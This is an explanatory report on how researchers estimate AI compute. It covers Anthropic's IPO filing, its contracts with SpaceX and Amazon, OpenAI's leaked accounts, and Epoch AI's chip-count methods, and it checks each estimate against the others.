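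Estimating how many chips past spending paid for requires an hourly price per chip. The $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of 2026 is about $2.06 million an hour. At $3 an hour per H100-equivalent, that would pay for an average of about 690,000 of them, and at $1.50 it would pay for about 1.4 million. Real prices depend on the chip and the length of the contract. Anthropic disclosed that short-term capacity costs it much more than long contracts, so its average price also depends on its mix of the two.

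The conversion can still catch large mistakes. Anthropic's first reported deal for SpaceX capacity covered Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the $3.1 billion monthly bill covered that site alone, Anthropic would be paying about $14 per chip-hour, roughly nine times what the Chinese university paid to rent H200s. The bill must cover much more hardware. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cover about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

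Future commitments are harder to convert into amounts of compute, because computing usually gets cheaper. Suppose Anthropic spends its Amazon minimum evenly, at $11 billion a year for ten years, while the price of compute falls by 30% a year. Its spending in year *t* would buy 1/0.7^(*t* − 1) times as much compute as in year one, or about 25 times as much by year ten. Over the whole contract, Anthropic would get eight times as much compute as today's price implies. If the contract instead fixes the price for ten years, a calculation from today's price is right. Anthropic's filing doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, so the total of $900.9 billion can't be turned into a meaningful number of chips.

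### When a developer files only in confidence

OpenAI has also submitted a draft S-1 but has postponed its listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The draft is not public and may never be if OpenAI abandons the listing, so researchers have to rely on the company's statements, leaks, testimony and its suppliers' accounts.

This makes comparisons between Anthropic and OpenAI unreliable. Reuters compared Anthropic's $518 billion with Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion infrastructure plan. The amounts are similar, but Anthropic had signed most of the contracts behind its figure, while Stargate was an announced plan whose cost OpenAI expected to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX.

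Developers' announcements can differ substantially from their contracts, as Anthropic's apparently did before its S-1 became public. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, from AllMind, a company that sells AI tools for investment research, counted more than $180 billion of compute commitments in Anthropic's public announcements up to early September 2026. But at the end of June, Anthropic already had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases. If AllMind's count was complete, the announcements understated the contracts by about a third.

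The opposite happened with the Pentagon's awards, where the announcements were far larger than the commitments, so a researcher studying OpenAI can't correct its announcements by applying a standard discount.

Other companies' filings can supply some of the missing information. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (July 2026), Cape Fear Advisors pieced together part of Anthropic's funding from Amazon's quarterly report. The report recorded $8 billion of investment in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and a credit facility that would open as Amazon delivered compute. These details were good evidence that Anthropic's funding depended on deliveries, but the report did not give the size of the compute contract. Anthropic's later S-1 gave the contract's $110 billion minimum, its dates and the conditions for leaving. A checker has none of these terms for OpenAI unless a supplier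 publishes them or someone leaks the contract.

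## Do suppliers' filings and leaked accounts agree with the buyer's?

OpenAI's contracts are still private, but its suppliers keep their own records of the same deals, and some file with the SEC. Counterparty matching means comparing the two sides' records of one contract.

The invented health ministry's contract with Northgate Cloud illustrates which lines to compare. Nine months in, Northgate has delivered $30 million of capacity from a $60 million order, and the ministry has paid $20 million.

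| Ministry's accounts | Northgate's accounts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Compute expense | Revenue from that customer | $30 million |
| Unpaid bills | Money customers owe | $10 million |
| Purchase commitments still to be delivered | Contracted revenue not yet earned | $30 million |

Neither set of accounts includes the $300 million ceiling, because the ministry doesn't have to order anything more. If Northgate had also lent the ministry money or owned part of it, the notes on related parties (owners, executives and others with a close connection) should describe that.

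Suppliers' and buyers' accounts rarely match exactly. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Nvidia's in late January, so a researcher has to add up quarters to get calendar-year figures, and Nvidia's quarters still end about a month after calendar quarters. Credits also make payment records understate what a customer used. When a customer uses $10 million of cloud credits, the cloud company delivers $10 million of computing and receives no cash for it.

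Companies can also book sales made through a middleman either gross or net. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through Amazon's and Google's platforms in 2025 and paid them roughly $351 million in fees. Anthropic books the whole sale as revenue and the fee as an expense. If the platforms record only their fee, the same sales appear as $2.16 billion in Anthropic's books and $351 million in theirs. The research firm Sacra warns that OpenAI and Anthropic treat such sales differently, so even their revenues are hard to compare.

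Suppliers often don't name the buyer. Quartz's *3 Nvidia customers have each spent $10 billion on chips this year* describes a 2024 report in which Nvidia listed Customers A, B and C at 12% of quarterly revenue each. Customer D, the largest over nine months, was missing from that quarter's list, presumably because it had fallen below the 10% threshold for being listed.

Press releases sometimes name a buyer that the supplier's SEC filings leave out. Broadcom told the SEC that it had guaranteed $29 billion for "a customer", and Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom's press release about the same financing named Anthropic. CoreWeave announced a deal with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, but did not name Anthropic in its SEC filings.

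### The SpaceX contract, one document at a time

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is the best public example of matching a buyer's filings to a supplier's, because both companies filed for a stock market listing within months of each other. They did not give a price when they announced the deal on 6 May 2026 (AESOP Academy, 2026). Later documents include the price, but each one read alone gives a different idea of the deal.

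| Date in 2026 | Document | What it gives | What it suggests on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Announcement | Over 300 megawatts, no price | One rented site at an unknown cost |
| 20 May | SpaceX's S-1 | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | A contract worth about $45 billion |
| Summer | SpaceX's second-quarter report | 19.5% of revenue from "Customer B" | An unnamed buyer spent about $1.5 billion |
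| September | Anthropic's draft S-1 | Up to $84.5 billion | A deal almost twice as big as in May |
| October | SpaceX's third-quarter report | 34.5% of revenue from "Customer B" | An unnamed buyer spent about $5 billion |
| October | Anthropic's public S-1 | Up to $120.5 billion, and about $3.1 billion a month from December | A deal almost three times as big as in May |

The May figure was accurate for the agreements that existed then. Willison (2026) quotes the passage from SpaceX's S-1, which covers capacity at both Colossus sites and allows for "a reduced fee" in May and June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculates the total correctly. At $1.25 billion a month, the 35 months from July 2026 to May 2029 come to $43.75 billion, plus whatever Anthropic paid for May and June 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson also confirmed the monthly price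 to Business Insider, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that SpaceX had not filed the contract itself, and that on 29 May the SEC's staff asked whether it had considered doing so.

The totals in the two later Anthropic documents are higher mainly because the companies added agreements. Even if Anthropic had paid $3.1 billion a month since October 2026, it couldn't reach $120.5 billion by May 2029, so at least one of the newer agreements probably runs until later in 2029.

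SpaceX never named Customer B. Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) reports that Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic from a single anonymous source, and that Anthropic declined to comment. The size of the spending supports that identification. SpaceX's third-quarter revenue was $14.58 billion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026), and Customer B's share was about $5.03 billion. SpaceX's only other known large computing customer is Google, which pays about $920 million a month, or $2.76 billion in a full quarter, little more than half of what Customer B spent.

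If Customer B is Anthropic, it spent $5.03 billion, about a third more than the $3.75 billion that three months at the May price would have cost. A forecaster relying on SpaceX's S-1 would have missed that extra capacity until October. The $5.03 billion is about half of the roughly $9.8 billion that Anthropic recorded for all its compute that quarter. Checking that one supplier's share is smaller than the total is a weak test, but it would have exposed a large error.

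Live in the Future's outside estimate for the second quarter was less accurate. It put Anthropic's payments at $1.875 billion, assuming half the fee in May and the full fee in June. The 19.5% share in The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* works out to $1.52 billion, so the estimate was 23% too high because it didn't account for the reduced fee in June.

The cloud agreements that SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion of contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE. That is far less than the headline values for Anthropic and Google alone, which were about $45 billion and $30 billion. The gap is probably because a supplier can only count revenue that the customer is committed to paying, and either side could end the Anthropic agreement on 90 days' notice.

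Ninety days of payments from both customers would total only about $6.5 billion, so the customers must have been committed for longer than the notice period. Anthropic's later filing is consistent with this. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that neither side can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, a condition missing from the passage in SpaceX's S-1. Either the terms changed when the companies added capacity, or SpaceX's summary left out the condition.

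Suppliers also talk about sales they hope to make. In November Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, almost six times the capacity SpaceX reported for the end of September. Neither company has disclosed an order, so the supplier's claim cannot be checked against either company's accounts.

### When the supplier also provides the money

A supplier's and a buyer's accounts can agree and still overstate how much the buyer could afford on its own. If Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Amazon's cloud, Amazon correctly records $5 billion of revenue and Anthropic correctly records $5 billion of compute spending. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) called such arrangements circular and said they reminded some people in Silicon Valley of the dot-com bubble.

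Three of Anthropic's suppliers have promised it funding worth roughly a quarter or more of what it expects to buy from them.

| Supplier | Funding for Anthropic | Anthropic's purchases | Funding as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $33 billion in total | At least $110 billion | Up to 30% |
| Broadcom | $42 billion of notes | $161.2 billion of rent | About 26% |
| AMD | Up to $5 billion of shares bought | Over $20 billion | Up to 25% |

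These shares are only rough, because the funding and the purchases cover different periods, and Anthropic can spend Amazon's investment elsewhere.

Researchers can also compare the two sides' figures for Amazon's investment in Anthropic. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* reports $13 billion invested and an option on $20 billion more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* puts the amount invested at about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion to come, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites the same $18 billion from Amazon's quarterly report. Both splits total $33 billion. The most likely explanation is that $5 billion moved from promised to invested, since Amazon releases money in $5 billion installments as the partnership reaches computing-capacity milestones.

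Broadcom's funding is the most closely tied to the purchase. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes pay the rent on Anthropic's chips, and that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Each dollar of rent covered by the notes would grow to $1.54 of debt after five years. Anthropic would record the rent as an expense without having paid it, so a leaked bank statement would show far less spending than the accounts.

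This affects forecasts but not estimates of past compute, since the supplier delivered the chips whoever paid for them. A supplier whose share price falls may stop investing, and the buyer's orders would then depend on the buyer's revenue and other investors. Anthropic is less exposed to this risk than it was, because it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

### Testing a leak about Anthropic's Amazon bills

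In October 2025 the blogger Ed Zitron, in *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, published what he said were Anthropic's monthly Amazon bills. The figures totaled $2.66 billion for January to September 2025. Zitron didn't name his source, but said that other sources had confirmed the figures, which he described as cash payments after discounts and credits.

A year later, Anthropic reported in its S-1 that it spent $2.33 billion on all compute in the first half of 2025. This doesn't contradict Zitron's larger figure for one supplier, which covers three more months. The bills he reported for January to June come to $1.44 billion, or 62% of the S-1's total. The remaining $890 million would have gone to Google and other suppliers.

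The full-year figure is also compatible with the others. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reading of a draft, gives $7.3 billion for 2025. That leaves about $5 billion for July to December, of which Zitron's Amazon bills for July to September account for $1.23 billion.

The test is loose, because any Amazon bill of up to $2.33 billion for the first half would have passed. If the true bill was $1.44 billion, Zitron could have published a figure 60% too high without contradicting the S-1. The monthly amounts, the 2024 bills and the split between suppliers remain untested. Companies can also pay for something in one year and record the expense in another. Zitron cites a report in The Information that more than half of the $5.6 billion Anthropic burned in 2024 went on a one-off payment for access to data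 centres. That would be at least $2.8 billion, twice the Amazon bills he found for the whole year, so the payment must have gone to someone else or been missing from the bills he saw.

The S-1 is a better test of Zitron's own estimates. He didn't know what Anthropic paid Google, so he calculated totals assuming it was 25%, 50% or 100% of the Amazon bill. For the first half of 2025, those assumptions give $1.80 billion, $2.16 billion and $2.88 billion. The middle total is 7% below the S-1's. His monthly revenue estimates, which he based on press reports, add up to between $1.14 billion and $1.15 billion for the same six months, compared with $1.16 billion in the S-1.

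His forecast was much less accurate than his figures. He saw no way for Anthropic to become profitable without drastic price rises, because costs seemed to rise in proportion to revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) puts compute costs at about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. The bills were probably right, but 21 months of them weren't enough to show how costs would change when revenue grew fourteenfold.

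### OpenAI's accounts at second hand

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's 2025 accounts also comes from Zitron. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, June 2026) published figures from audited financial statements that Zitron had seen, and the Financial Times independently verified them. Fortune (2026) and Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public*, repeated the figures and credited Zitron and the Financial Times, so they add no independent confirmation of the leak.

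OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion and its costs were $34 billion. It recorded just over half of those costs, $17.2 billion, as expenses to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier and one of its largest shareholders. Of that, $10.59 billion was for research and development, which Zitron thought was mostly training. Another $6.05 billion was for serving customers, 81% of OpenAI's total spending in that category.

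The $17.2 billion may not all be for compute, because OpenAI has also paid Microsoft a 20% share of its revenue, which would be up to $2.6 billion for 2025. Depending on whether the expenses include that share, Microsoft's computing services cost OpenAI between $14.6 billion and $17.2 billion. The $16 billion of cloud spending that Epoch AI took from press reports is within that range, although it was meant to cover every cloud supplier.

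At the end of the year OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion, about two and a half months of average bills, so a record of cash payments would have trailed the accounts by billions of dollars. To finish matching the two companies' accounts, a researcher would need Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for the second half of one Microsoft financial year and the first half of the next.

The leak also differs from at least one earlier estimate. Sacra estimated that OpenAI spent $8.4 billion running its models for users in 2025 and had a gross margin of 33%. The audited cost of revenue was $7.5 billion, which gives a margin of 43%. Both could be right if OpenAI counts some of the cost of free users as marketing, but Sacra's figures can't be treated as entries in the accounts.

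The figure that got the most attention, a net loss of $38.5 billion, is nearly useless for tracing purchases. It includes a $41.55 billion charge that reflects changes in the value of investors' rights, not spending on computing.

### Rebuilding accounts before a filing

Some analysts tried to work out what was in Anthropic's S-1 before it became public. Smalera (2026) wrote one such reconstruction, *Anthropic's S-1*, in June for Augment, a company that serves investors in private shares. It relied on company announcements, press reports and SpaceX's filing.

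| Item | June reconstruction | Later filing |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.8 billion | About $4.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Operating profit, second quarter | $559 million | $974 million |
| Amazon contract | Over $100 billion | At least $110 billion |
| SpaceX contract | Over $40 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Leased Google chips | About $36 billion of debt | $161.2 billion of rent |

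The revenue figures were close because Anthropic had given them to investors, who passed them to reporters. Profit was much further off because small errors in revenue and costs make a large difference to it. The second-quarter figures were also projections Anthropic made before the quarter ended.

Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) went further in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* and forecast a quarter that had just begun. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a model of AI companies' finances built up from individual products and customer types. They wrote that a Wall Street Journal article had confirmed the model's accuracy, but SemiAnalysis has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

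The forecast now looks doubtful. Compute rose from 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. An operating profit above $1 billion would have required all other costs to grow by no more than about 21% while revenue grew by 46%. Some of those costs, such as the fees to cloud platforms, rise with sales.

Smalera's list of commitments was the least complete part of his reconstruction. Some of the gap comes from timing or definitions, since Anthropic expanded the SpaceX deal after June, and the debt that pays for chips differs from the rent on them. But his list also omitted Google's and Microsoft's cloud contracts. Amazon's $100 billion, the only comparable item he included, was less than two-fifths of Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments at the end of June. An outsider can include a contract only after one of the parties has published it, so a reconstruction like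 this gives a minimum for what the company has signed.

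## Can chip purchases be worked out from suppliers' revenue?

Researchers can estimate chip sales from the revenue of the few companies that make AI chips, rather than by piecing together a developer's contracts. Nvidia, the largest, reports its AI revenue every quarter, and dividing that revenue by the price of a chip gives a rough count of the chips it sold. Epoch AI uses this method for most of its sales estimates, including much of its estimate that chip makers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

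### Revenue divided by price

For one chip model in one quarter, the calculation is

*N* = *R* × *h* × *s* / *P*

where *N* is the number of chips, *R* is Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, *h* is the share of that revenue that comes from hardware, *s* is the share of hardware revenue that comes from this model, and *P* is the model's average price. Multiplying each *N* by the chip's speed relative to an H100, then adding up the models, gives a total in H100-equivalents.

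The revenue figure is the most reliable input. Nvidia reports computing revenue separately from networking, which covers the cables and switches that connect chips. It was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111.0 billion in the following nine months. Software and cloud services brought in only about $2 billion in 2024, so Epoch sets *h* between roughly 95% and 99%.

Nvidia does not regularly publish sales by model, so Epoch estimates *s* from executives' comments to investors on quarterly results. The main split is between the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia reported $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025, and Blackwell made up nearly 70% of computing revenue in the next quarter. Where executives give no such figures, Epoch uses its own judgement.

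The price is the least certain input, because Nvidia rarely reveals what customers pay. Epoch uses press reports and analysts' estimates to set a price range for each chip.

| Chip | Price range in Epoch's model | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, sold in 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | Press reports and analysts |
| H100 and H200, sold in 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | Analysts, and a disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive |
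| H20, a slower chip for China, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | Press reports |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $33,000–42,000 | Prices of racks that hold 72 chips |
| B300 (upgraded Blackwell) | $38,000–49,000 | The B200 range plus 10–20% |
| Google's TPU v7 | $9,800–14,700 | Production cost plus the supplier's margin |

One difficulty is that Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, which raises its revenue per chip. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the chips alone. But Nvidia seems to have sold only a minority of its chips this way, and Epoch thinks the other server parts made up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch widened its price ranges to allow for this.

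The $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025 would equal about 262,000 chips at $42,000 each, or 333,000 at $33,000 each. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the count will be about 9% too low.

An error in the revenue split can make the estimated number of chips too high and the estimated compute too low, or the reverse. Suppose Epoch assigned to Hopper $10 billion of 2025 revenue that came from Blackwell. Using the midpoints of its price ranges, it would count about 391,000 Hoppers that didn't exist and miss about 269,000 Blackwells, so its chip total would be 122,000 too high. But a B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so its compute total would be too low by about 290,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the size of Colossus 1.

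### Checking the result against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Washington that, excluding China, the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Outsiders rarely get figures like these to test the method against.

Epoch's split of Nvidia's revenue attributes about $126 billion to Hopper chips. Dividing this by Huang's price of $25,000 gives 5 million chips, which he is unlikely to have rounded down to 4 million. An average price of about $30,000 gives 4.2 million, which is closer to his count, but that price is higher than his. Using its full model, Epoch estimates 4.3 million Hoppers, 7.5% more than Huang's figure.

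Rounding could explain much of the $26 billion difference in revenue. Some of it may also be revenue from servers, or from software if software's share is larger than Epoch assumes. Epoch also ignored the L40, a cheaper chip from the same period, so its Hopper total includes L40 sales. But an analyst forecast only $2–3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, and total L40 sales seem unlikely to have come close to $20 billion. The remaining possibility is that Epoch attributed too little revenue to the generations before and after Hopper.

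The Hopper count is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure, so some of the agreement comes from that adjustment. The Blackwell count is a better test, but only after working out what Huang was counting.

His presentation gave a figure of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) repeated it unadjusted, and TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) called the GPUs "units". But each Blackwell chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. According to small print on the slide, Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, so the figure equals 3 million chips of the kind that customers buy and Epoch counts.

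A reader could have caught the mistake from Nvidia's accounts, even without the small print. Adding the $11 billion of early Blackwell sales to all of Nvidia's computing revenue for the next nine months gives $122 billion. If that paid for 6 million chips, each would have cost about $20,000, less than Nvidia was charging for the older Hoppers. With 3 million chips, the average is about $41,000, though the real figure must be lower because some of the revenue came from Hoppers.

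Epoch's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips, about 15% below the 3 million implied by Huang's figure of 6 million dies, at two dies per chip. Rounding can't explain the gap, because 2.54 million chips contain just over 5 million dies, which Huang would not have rounded up to 6 million.

One possible explanation for the gap is how Epoch's model splits revenue between Hoppers and Blackwells. Its 300,000 surplus Hoppers represent about $7.7 billion at 2025 prices, enough to buy roughly 195,000 Blackwells and close about two-fifths of the gap. The other is that Epoch's Blackwell prices may be too high. At the middle of its ranges, its Blackwell chips cost about $100 billion in total, or $33,000 each if there were really 3 million. That is the bottom of Epoch's B200 range, but within the $30,000–35,000 that analysts at the bank HSBC estimated. Customers may also have bought more of the cheaper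 Blackwell versions than Epoch assumed.

Epoch judged the results close enough and left the difference unresolved. But the missing Blackwells represent roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents more compute than the extra Hoppers, a gap equal to about half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

### Chips that nobody sells

Google, Amazon and Huawei are harder to estimate than Nvidia because none of them reports comparable revenue from its AI chips.

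Until 2026 Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them, so they produced no sales revenue. Google pays Broadcom to turn its designs into finished chips, so Epoch estimates Google's spending on TPUs from Broadcom's AI revenue, which was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. Broadcom's executives have said that custom chips make up 65–70% of that revenue and networking the rest. Epoch subtracts Meta's spending from the custom-chip revenue, which leaves about $7–7.5 billion for Google. Meta's spending is public only because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board.

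These chips have no market price to divide the revenue by, so Epoch estimates one. It adds up the cost of the silicon, memory and assembly to get a production cost *c*, then calculates the price as *c* / (1 − *m*), where *m* is Broadcom's profit margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for $2,000 at a 50% margin and $2,857 at 65%. Epoch considers both margins plausible, and the estimated number of chips is 43% higher at the lower margin.

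The mix of TPU versions matters even more, because a billion dollars buys about 370,000 of the v5e, a cheap chip for running trained models, but only 83,000 of the v7. Epoch's split between versions relies heavily on conversations with experts and analysts, so outsiders can't check it against published figures.

Amazon also keeps its own Trainium chips. In January 2026 Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", so the estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.8.

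Epoch had started from two Amazon campuses that it believes mainly serve Anthropic, and used satellite images and company statements to estimate that they held about a million Trainium2 chips. To estimate the total number of Trainium2 chips, it divided that count by guesses at the share of Anthropic's Trainium capacity at those sites and the share of all Trainium2 capacity that Anthropic used. If the count at the two sites and Amazon's figure are both right, the campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, far more than the original estimate implied.

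Epoch now uses Amazon's figure. That figure is still uncertain, because "landed" could mean delivered or running, and Amazon gave it five weeks after the end of the year. Epoch suggests it could be off by perhaps 10% either way.

Epoch has neither revenue figures nor a chip count from the company for Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, so it compares analysts' estimates. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 chips, the brokerage Bernstein 700,000, and the US Commerce Department only 200,000. Epoch chose about 800,000, mostly because SemiAnalysis gave much more detail. Epoch suspects that the Commerce Department's figure leaves out chips made with imported parts.

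That choice produces an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents for 2025, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The sources differ by more than the width of that interval. Even if all 200,000 chips in the Commerce Department's count were Huawei's faster model, they would equal only about 155,000 H100-equivalents, below the bottom of Epoch's range. A reader who gives the department's figure any real weight should use a wider interval.

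### From chips sold to chips owned

Nvidia's filings don't show who ends up with its chips. According to *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, an outside analysis from late 2024, the large anonymous customers in those filings are mostly middlemen such as Dell, which build the chips into servers. So a report that four customers provided 46% of Nvidia's revenue is not evidence that four AI companies own 46% of its chips.

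Nvidia estimates how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers. Epoch AI takes these to be Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Their share has been around half, but dividing it among the five requires analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta at 9.3%, Amazon at 7.5% and Google at 5.6%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated the number of chips bought in 2024 instead, at 485,000 for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta.

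Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year, about 50% more than Omdia counted. Omdia's count may cover only part of the year, and Meta never confirmed that it carried out the plan, so we can't tell from these two figures which is right.

Epoch had no recent analyst estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for most of 2025, so it adjusted older estimates to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the hyperscalers' spending on buildings and equipment. For example, it raised Meta's share from about 11% to 13%. The lower figure would have implied that Meta was spending a smaller part of its budget on Nvidia chips than before, which Epoch thought unlikely during an AI boom.

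It also had to allow for discounts for large buyers. If hyperscalers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than other buyers, each dollar buys them (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average price implies. With *h* at 50% and *d* between 5% and 10%, that is 3–6% more chips.

By this method, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, and Meta owned about 2.3 million. Most of Google's were TPUs, so uncertainty about Broadcom's margin makes its figure uncertain too. The five hyperscalers together owned around 60% of the AI compute in Nvidia chips.

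Epoch counts chips as owned by a company even if outside investors hold part of them, and it warns readers not to use the figures as financial data. Its main figures for China leave out smuggled chips, which it estimates separately at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The top of that range is four times the roughly 400,000 that Chinese customers had bought from Nvidia through official channels since 2022.

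Epoch's totals mostly follow revenue, which Nvidia records when it delivers chips to its first customer, often a server maker. In the six stages, these chips count as *delivered*, but they may not have reached the company that will run them.

### From chips owned to chips used

The last step is to work out how much of this compute the leading AI developers have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute "used" by five of them, meaning compute available for their work. It counts only operational chips, even if they are idle, so its figures fall between the *delivered* and *used* stages.

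The error grows with each step of Epoch's estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Epoch starts with the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, multiplies by the share already installed and running, then by DeepMind's share of those.

| Step | Median | 90% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google owned | 4.98 million | 4.25–5.85 million | 1.4 |
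| Installed and running | 3.42 million | 2.62–4.55 million | 1.7 |
| Available to DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |

An interval's width can be measured by *w*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its top to its bottom. If the errors are independent, *w*² for a product is the sum of the *w*² of its factors. Here *w*² is about 0.10 for the chips owned, 0.22 for the share running and 0.55 for DeepMind's share. DeepMind's share therefore contributes almost two-thirds of the total, so even a perfect count of Google's chips would hardly narrow the final interval.

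Epoch says its estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's AI compute involves "significant guesswork". Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's AI compute served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch guesses that 35% of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and that DeepMind gets 57% of the other half, which it shares with advertising, search and other products. Averaging the two gives 46%.

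The five estimates for the end of 2025 rest on quite different evidence.

| Developer | H100-equivalents available | 90% interval | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | OpenAI's memo about its power capacity |
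| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Company statements about its data centres |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that the table doesn't show which had more compute. OpenAI's figure is better supported, because Epoch's cross-check against cloud spending gave a similar result, 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, with 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

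Meta's figure has the same weakness as DeepMind's. Meta runs large AI systems that choose posts and advertisements, and it does not publish how much compute they use. Epoch estimates the laboratory's share at 33% to 80%, a range it calls "pretty rough".

Compute totals also depend on what counts as a company's use. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own computers for its customers, and Epoch thinks OpenAI's figures probably exclude that compute. Counting it could add up to about 25% to OpenAI's total. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to sell its models, so Epoch's figure for Anthropic includes it.

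### Do the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI compute?

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had around 10–15%. The author called these estimates more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

The later estimates for each developer support this conclusion, though the margin is not always wide. They add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the 16 million working worldwide if installation took three months, or 51% of the 12 million working if it took six.

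But slower installation would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips. At the low end of Epoch's ranges for how many of their chips were running, the five developers' total falls to about 5.7 million, or 47% of 12 million. The finding still holds, but it could be wrong if DeepMind and Meta's laboratory had much larger shares of their parents' compute than Epoch guessed.

The world's remaining AI compute went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, models for images or biology, and other uses. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only American developers so far, so the remainder also includes compute used by Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek.

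This matters for forecasts because OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than chip production by taking a larger share of the existing supply. Suppose two developers together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which reaches about 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. After that, they could not keep growing faster than the industry. If they started with 30%, they would reach 84% in about three and a half years, so a ten-point error in today's share would move the date of the slowdown by more than a year.

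### When the estimates share their sources

Several public estimates of AI compute agree with one another, but their agreement is weak evidence if they rely on the same sources. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* gave 2024 figures that mostly matched Epoch's. Its author found Epoch's figures only after writing the post, but warned that the two sets of estimates were "not independent" because they probably used much of the same evidence.

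SemiAnalysis alone supplies evidence on Hopper and Blackwell prices, hyperscalers' discounts, Huawei's production, the cost of Trainium chips, and the shares of compute that go to DeepMind and Meta's lab. If its Blackwell prices were wrong, everyone who used them would be wrong in the same direction.

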